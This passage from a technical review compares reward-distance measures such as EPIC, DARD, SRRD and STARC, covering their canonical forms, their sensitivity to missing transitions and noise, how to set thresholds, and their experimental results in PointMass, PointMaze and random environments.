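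| Reward | X to Y | Z to X (impossible) | Y to Z (impossible) | Canonical form, X to Y | Canonical form, X to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| R₂ | 9 | 20 | −20 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| R₃ | −9 | −20 | 20 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

The canonical forms are 0 on the other two possible transitions. The canonical form of R₂ favours Z, although R₂ itself favours Y. R₁ and R₂ agree on every possible transition, but their DARD distance is 1 when the sample covers the four possible transitions equally. R₁ and R₃ rank policies in opposite orders, yet their distance is 0. DARD therefore makes both kinds of error even in a deterministic environment with a perfect transition model and no sampling noise.

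The example works only if impossible transitions have large rewards. In the paper's experiments, learned rewards were fairly insensitive to the mismatched pairs, but DARD's definition does not guarantee this.

### When transitions are missing from the data

EPIC and DARD assume that the tester can query the reward of any transition. Sometimes the tester has only a log of transitions and their rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* addresses this case with the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD).

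When the sampled version of EPIC averages rewards, it counts transitions missing from the log as zeros. Suppose shaping used a potential of 20 at s, and half the transitions out of s are missing. The average then removes only half of that potential, leaving −10 in the canonical form.

The paper measures this effect with eight states, one action and γ = 0.5. The reward is 1 everywhere, shaped with random potentials between −20 and 20. A perfect canonical form would give a fixed transition the same value for every potential. Over 1,000 trials, the standard deviation of EPIC's value was 0 when the log contained every transition, 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing. The values from DARD and SRRD varied less.

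Averaging only over the logged transitions would remove the potentials of s and s' completely, but would leave those of their successors. SRRD adds further terms to cancel these:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The sets of states are as follows:

- S₁ contains the successors of s', and S₂ the non-terminal successors of s.
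- S₃ contains every state from which a logged transition starts, and S₄ the successors of those states.
- S₅ contains the successors of S₁, and S₆ the successors of S₂.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For example, the term with R(s', A, S₁) contributes γ²Φ(S₁), and the one with R(S₁, A, S₅) contributes −γ²Φ(S₁).

All but the last two terms pair states with their own successors, so the log probably contains the transitions they need. The last two terms mix states from different parts of the log, and many of their transitions will be missing. But S₃ includes S₂, and S₄ includes S₁, so the log contains at least some data for these terms.

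SRRD is exactly invariant to shaping if all the rewards in its averages are available. For incomplete data, the paper compares the methods by how much shaping each leaves behind, divided by the product of the largest reward and the number of terms in the canonical form. This favours SRRD because it has eight terms and EPIC and DARD have four, so the same amount of leftover shaping counts half as much for SRRD. The analysis also assumes that almost all transitions from states to their own successors are present, which may not hold in a small log.

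The researchers tested SRRD in seven domains, including a gridworld, the game StarCraft II and hospital records. In one experiment, they used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were more similar, and rewards from different agents more distinct, than under EPIC and DARD. It also did better when the researchers used regression to fill in the missing rewards.

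SRRD takes more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions to compare and 1,000 state-action pairs for the averages, SRRD takes on the order of a billion operations and EPIC a million. Like EPIC and DARD, SRRD does not remove redistribution.

### Noise in the Reacher estimates

To estimate a STARC distance in a large environment, the tester has to approximate a value function with a neural network, which adds noise.

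Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance in Reacher between the true reward and each of four others. The distance ranges from 0 to 2 because they did not halve it. For two vectors of length 1 at a distance d, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − d²/2. The last column applies this formula to the estimates, which is valid if they behave like ordinary Euclidean distances.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Expected exact distance | Cosine implied by the estimate |
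|---|---|---|---|
| The same reward, randomly shaped | 0.8968 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.2570 | small | 0.21 |
| A random reward | 1.3778 | about 1.41 | 0.05 |
| The negated reward | 1.706 | 2 | −0.46 |

The ranking is as expected, but the equivalent pair's estimated distance is almost halfway along the scale. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That doesn't explain the negated reward, whose estimate is too small. Independent noise in the two canonical forms would explain both errors, because it moves the cosine towards 0 and the distance towards √2 (about 1.41).

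If the signal makes up a share r of each form's squared length, the expected cosine is about r times the true cosine. The estimate of r is 0.60 from the shaped pair and 0.46 from the negated pair. Dividing the second-target reward's cosine by these values gives 0.35 and 0.46, or distances of about 1.14 and 1.04. Even after this rough correction, the second-target reward is further from the true reward than Skalse and colleagues expected.

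### Setting a threshold

An exact test can require the distance between two reward functions to be zero, but a test based on samples needs a tolerance. A tolerance that works for one task may not work for another. In the DARD experiments, policies were good at a distance of 0.110 in Bouncing Balls but bad at 0.064 in Reacher.

A tester can calibrate the tolerance with pairs whose exact distance is known. Shaping the reference reward with random potentials gives pairs that should have a distance of 0, and negating the reference reward gives a pair that should have the maximum distance. In Reacher, these controls would show that equivalent rewards can have an estimated distance of 0.90, and that a tester using a cut-off of 0.5 would reject every pair.

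Using several shaped copies of the reference is better than using one. Suppose the tester measures the reference's distance to 19 copies and calls the candidate different only if it is farther from the reference than all of them. If the candidate is equivalent and its estimate is as noisy as theirs, the chance of wrongly calling it different is 1 in 20. The shaping potentials need to be realistic in size, since larger ones usually make the values harder to approximate. Comparing the reference with itself would understate the noise, because the errors are nearly the same on both sides and cancel.

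Any noise makes a Pearson distance positive, so the confidence interval for two equivalent rewards will usually exclude zero. The tester should therefore check whether the interval's upper end is below the tolerance, instead of checking whether the interval contains zero. Small errors also look large on this scale. If noise adds 1% to the variance of one of two otherwise identical lists of rewards, the distance is 0.05.

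Gleave and colleagues ran a quick version of EPIC with 4,096 samples on a simple control task. It made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, and its 95% intervals were at most 0.023 wide. But the intervals account only for noise from sampling the chosen distribution. If the transitions came from an expert, the Mirage reward would pass at any tolerance above 0.00009. The tester therefore has to repeat the comparison with other coverage distributions, and a pass under one doesn't cancel a failure under another.

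### Reward models for language models

The same problem affects reward models that score a language model's responses. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* cites 2024 benchmarks by Lambert and colleagues that assess such models on communication, safety and reasoning. A benchmark contains only some of the possible prompts and responses, just as a coverage distribution covers only some of the possible transitions.

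Suppose the original language model gives a certain response with probability 1 in 100,000. Two reward models agree on every other response, but one of them scores this response 15α higher than all the others, where α is the weight of the KL penalty. A sample of 1,000 responses misses it 99% of the time, so the two reward models would probably appear identical. But the best policy for that reward model under the penalty multiplies the response's odds by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, and gives it 97% of the time.

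## How the tests compare in experiments

Most of the evidence on how the tests perform comes from two papers. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC, NPEC, ERC and policy training on simulated control tasks. In 2023, Skalse and colleagues compared EPIC, DARD and STARC in randomly generated environments.

### Hand-written rewards in PointMass

In PointMass, an agent on a line accelerates left or right to reach the origin. Gleave and colleagues wrote five rewards for this task. The sparse reward gives 1 within 0.05 of the origin and 0 elsewhere. The dense reward adds |x'| − |x| to the sparse reward, where x and x' are the agent's positions before and after the step. Both rewards come with and without a penalty for acceleration. The fifth reward is −|x|.

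The term |x'| − |x| rewards the agent for moving away from its goal, but it doesn't change the policy ordering because it is potential shaping with Φ(x) = |x|, apart from a discount factor that the printed formula omits. The correct distance between the sparse and dense rewards is therefore 0, with or without the penalty.

With transitions from a random policy, EPIC gave both equivalent pairs a distance below 0.001. NPEC gave one equivalent pair a distance of 0.58, and ERC gave one a distance of 0.56. Both results are false negatives at any sensible cut-off.

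The exact NPEC distance would be 0, so the 0.58 is entirely search error. The search failed to recover a potential as simple as |x|. ERC failed because PointMass episodes start in random positions, so shaping changes each return by a different amount. ERC's distance of 0.56 means the returns of two equivalent rewards had a correlation of only 0.37.

ERC's confidence intervals did not reflect this error. The widest was 0.016, because the intervals measure only the noise from sampling episodes. Collecting more episodes would have narrowed them further around the wrong value.

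ERC did better with two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where all the rewards had similar shaping. In Hopper, EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, which is the distance between uncorrelated rewards. ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction, probably because an episode that moves forward tends to earn more under both, even if their values on single steps are unrelated.

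### Running times

Gleave and colleagues timed each method on all 25 comparisons among the five PointMass rewards. They ran most methods with several random seeds, but the number of seeds varied, so the table also gives the time for one seed.

| Method | Total time | Repetitions | Time per repetition | Widest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick version | 17 s | 3 | 6 s | 0.023 |
| ERC | 1,376 s | 1 | 1,376 s | 0.016 |
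| EPIC, full version | 6,738 s | 30 | 225 s | 0.006 |
| Policy training | 14,745 s | 3 | 4,915 s | not given |
| NPEC | 29,769 s | 3 | 9,923 s | 0.316 |

Full EPIC takes about half as much total time as policy training, but one repetition of EPIC is about 22 times faster. The total training time is an estimate, calculated as 15 times the 983 seconds it took to train one policy, to cover five rewards with three seeds each.

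The paper's main text gives NPEC's time as 31 hours, but the appendix gives 29,769 seconds (8.3 hours) for the same set of distances. Neither passage explains the difference. The appendix timings come from a machine with no other work running, so the longer time may come from a busier machine, but this is a guess. The main text's "less than two hours" for EPIC and ERC is consistent with the appendix. By either figure, NPEC took longer than policy training, which it was meant to make unnecessary.

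Which method is fastest also depends on whether environment steps or reward queries take longer. One repetition of full EPIC uses 65,536 environment steps but about a billion reward queries, because it pairs each of 32,768 transitions with 32,768 other samples. ERC uses 6.55 million of each. EPIC therefore suits a slow simulator or a real robot. If the reward is a large neural network, the billion queries could take longer than everything else, and the quick version of EPIC, which uses about 17 million queries, is more practical.

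### Learned rewards in PointMaze

In the second task, PointMaze, a point has to move around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for it. They learned one by regression on the true reward's values and one from preference comparisons. They learned the other two with Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one depending on the state alone and the other on the state and action. All the training data came from the true reward or from an expert policy trained on it, with no human input.

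Policies were trained from scratch on each reward with nine seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table lists, in order, each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two, then the trained policies' average returns under the true reward.

| Reward | EPIC | NPEC | ERC | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
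|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | below 0.001 | at most 0.003 | 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 / 0.034 / 0.026 | 0.001 / 0.039 / 0.0004 | 0.010 / 0.091 / 0.002 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 / 0.100 / 0.057 | 0.009 / 1.333 / 0.010 | 0.025 / 0.360 / 0.020 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 / 0.520 / 0.404 | 0.817 / 2.706 / 0.488 | 0.549 / 0.523 / 0.240 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
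| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 / 0.930 / 0.894 | 1.067 / 2.040 / 1.039 | 0.803 / 0.722 / 0.964 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

In both mazes, two of the rewards train good policies and two train bad ones. With transitions from the random policy or the mixture, all three distances separate the good rewards from the bad by a wide margin.

The tests differ when a tester has to choose one cut-off without knowing which kind of transitions will be available. For EPIC, any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.40 classifies all four rewards correctly in all three columns. For ERC, no cut-off works, because the preference reward, which is good, scores 0.360 on the expert's transitions, while the state-only adversarial reward, which is bad, scores 0.240 on the mixture. NPEC has the same problem, with 1.333 for a good reward and 0.488 for a bad one. NPEC can't exceed 1, so its values above 1 on the expert's transitions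 also show that the search failed. This comparison leaves out Mirage, the reward built to fool the tests, which EPIC rated as nearly identical to the true reward on the expert's transitions.

The distances predict large failures but not small differences in return. In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward did better than those trained on the regression reward, although the preference reward is two to three times as far from the true reward as the regression reward is. The 95% interval for average return is −5.22 to −4.88 for the preference reward, −6.83 to −5.63 for the regression reward, and −7.14 to −5.82 for the true reward. The first interval lies entirely above the other two, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the difference. None of these distances measures how easy a reward is to learn from, which varies between rewards.

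Four rewards, none of them mediocre, are weak evidence that distance predicts return. Checkpoints saved while the learned rewards were training provide more data points. Across these checkpoints, the distances on mixture transitions closely tracked the regret of policies trained on each checkpoint, with one run per point.

Gleave and colleagues also present EPIC as more robust than the other tests to badly chosen transitions, but their results only partly support this. The two deliberately bad distributions that changed EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards, the small square and the wrong corner, also changed the NPEC and ERC rankings. ERC can't use the other two distributions because they contain no complete episodes. With the policy that goes to the wrong corner, EPIC and ERC still rated both good rewards as closer than both bad ones, but NPEC did not. With the small square, none of the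 three did.

### One reward, two verdicts

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize a reward while training that reward to score the expert's transitions above the policy's. The policy trained alongside a reward that depended only on the state had a true return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained from scratch on the finished reward averaged −27.3. When the reward also depended on the action, the two returns were −5.05 and −30.7.

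Both rewards would pass a test that looked only at the original policy but fail one that trained a new policy. The second test is the relevant one if the reward is for later use, because whoever reuses it will train a new policy. The original policy is weak evidence about the finished reward because it learned from a long series of earlier versions. Its good performance is also partly due to selection, since Gleave and colleagues kept the run with the highest true return out of five adversarial runs.

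The new policies' low return could be the result of a training failure, as it was for the shaped reward in the small environment. That is less likely because both adversarial rewards are also far from the true one when measured by the direct distances, which don't require training a policy on the learned reward.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions that the original policies make and wrong elsewhere. The distances on the expert's transitions don't fit this explanation well. The original policies do about as well as policies trained on the true reward, so they presumably make similar transitions to the expert. Yet on those transitions the state-and-action reward has an EPIC distance of 0.930, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.73 with the true reward after removing shaping. Impossible transitions may have distorted that figure, but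 ERC, which uses only real episodes, gives a distance of 0.722, which corresponds to almost no correlation. Apparently a policy can behave well even when the reward learned alongside it is wrong on the transitions the policy makes.

### Random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well each distance tracks regret in 192 generated environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Transitions were random, and each action could lead to about five states.

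In each environment, the researchers drew 16 pairs of rewards, R₁ and R₂, with an independent random value for every transition. They then scaled, shifted or shaped many of these rewards at random. Two rewards generated this way are almost always unrelated, so to get closer pairs as well, they moved from R₁ to R₂ in 16 equal steps and compared R₁ with the reward at each step. Across 192 environments, this produced 192 × 16 × 16 = 49,152 comparisons.

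The paper calculates regret for each pair of rewards by finding the best policy for each reward, measuring what that policy loses under the other reward as a fraction of the available range, and averaging the two losses. It then correlates this regret with each of 222 distances (the paper's count of 223 includes the regret itself). Most of these distances combine a way of removing irrelevant differences, a norm for removing scale, and a norm for measuring the final distance.

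With the Euclidean norm (L²) used both to normalize rewards and to measure the distance between them, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. STARC's canonical form was the advantage function under a random policy. Its correlation rose to 0.873 with the L¹ norm, which adds absolute values instead of squares, but this still left about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained.

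### How much the norm matters

The next table shows the range of results for each canonical form when only the two norms change. It leaves out distances computed without the scaling step, none of which had a correlation above 0.34.

| What happens to the reward first | L² for both | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | −0.048 | 0.633 |
| EPIC's canonical form | 0.778 | 0.052 | 0.830 |
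| DARD's canonical form | 0.782 | 0.095 | 0.861 |
| Shaping to the smallest possible reward | 0.778 | 0.489 | 0.815 |
| Shaping with the value function V^π | 0.782 | −0.044 | 0.876 |
| Advantage function (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.707 | 0.873 |

EPIC's correlation ranges from 0.052 to 0.830 depending on the choice of norm, which has a much larger effect than the choice between EPIC and STARC. The worst EPIC variant removes scale using a norm that ignores impossible transitions, then takes the largest difference over all transitions, including impossible ones. About 84% of the transitions in these environments are impossible, so the final distance mostly reflects values that the scaling step did not take into account.

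STARC avoids this because the advantage function has the same value for every outcome of an action. Weighting outcomes by their probability then multiplies the function's L¹ or L² norm by a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation.

Impossible transitions also explain much of EPIC's disadvantage in the main result. If both L² norms weight outcomes by probability, EPIC's correlation rises from 0.778 to 0.823 while STARC's stays at 0.856, so the gap shrinks by more than half. Shaping with V^π, which removes the effect of shaping but not of redistribution, reaches 0.845 with the same weights. With other norms it reaches 0.876, the highest correlation in the study, although it is not a STARC distance.

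The fourth row of the table uses the distance between two rewards after each is shaped to the smallest possible size, which leaves the remainder that an exact NPEC search would find with L² norms. This distance did as well as EPIC to three decimal places. The idea of removing as much shaping as possible is therefore sound, and NPEC's poor results in PointMass and PointMaze come from its search, while its clustering near 1 comes from its final formula.

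### How far to trust the results

The study of random environments probably understates the benefit of removing redistribution. Suppose R₁ and R₂ differ both by redistribution and in ways that matter. The reward one step from R₁ has moved a sixteenth of the way towards R₂ in both respects. A distance that counts redistribution still grows from step to step, as regret usually does, so the two correlate. Pairs that differ only by redistribution would have exposed the error, but the procedure almost never generates them.

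The measure of regret covers only the optimal policies, while STARC's guarantees concern every pair of policies. In the earlier example with three actions, two rewards with the same best action have a STARC distance of 0.23 but no regret by this measure. Such a case counts against STARC in the study, even though the distance correctly reflects a difference in policy ordering. The study's correlations measure usefulness for one purpose and do not test the guarantees. Skalse and colleagues also estimated returns from 32 simulated episodes, one from each state, although environments this small allow an exact calculation. The resulting noise probably lowers all the correlations somewhat.

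The 49,152 comparisons provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 3,072 original pairs of rewards, and the 16 steps between each pair share the same endpoints. STARC's 0.873 is also the result for the best of many variants, chosen on the same data. The best DARD variant reaches 0.861 and the best EPIC variant 0.830. STARC's consistency is more convincing, since it beats EPIC in 40 of 42 combinations when both use the same norms.

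Neither paper reports how often a cut-off would give the wrong answer, which is what a tester most needs to know. Even with a correlation of 0.856, a few pairs of reward functions could have a small distance and a large regret. Neither paper compares STARC with ERC or uses rewards learned from human judgments.

The EPIC and STARC papers each tested their own distance and found that it did best. Adam Gleave, first author of the EPIC paper, is also a co-author of the STARC paper.

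*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, by a Dartmouth group that took no part in either paper, describes STARC's correlation with regret as only "marginally tighter" than that of EPIC and DARD. That is fair for the best variants but not for the original versions. The group also objects that STARC needs a value function for each reward, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. This is a serious objection in large environments, where a neural network has to learn each value function. But the policy being evaluated never changes, so the same recorded transitions can be used for every reward, whereas policy training has to collect new data for each. Neither side gives running times that would settle the question. The Dartmouth group, too, was promoting its own distance, SRRD, which did better than EPIC and DARD when many transitions were missing.

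In the October 2026 study of language models that write rewards, which came from outside these groups, distance was almost unrelated to benchmark score on robot-arm tasks. This doesn't contradict the PointMaze results, because the policies were scored differently. The PointMaze experiments used the true reward both to measure distances and to score policies, while the robot-arm benchmark counted successful episodes.
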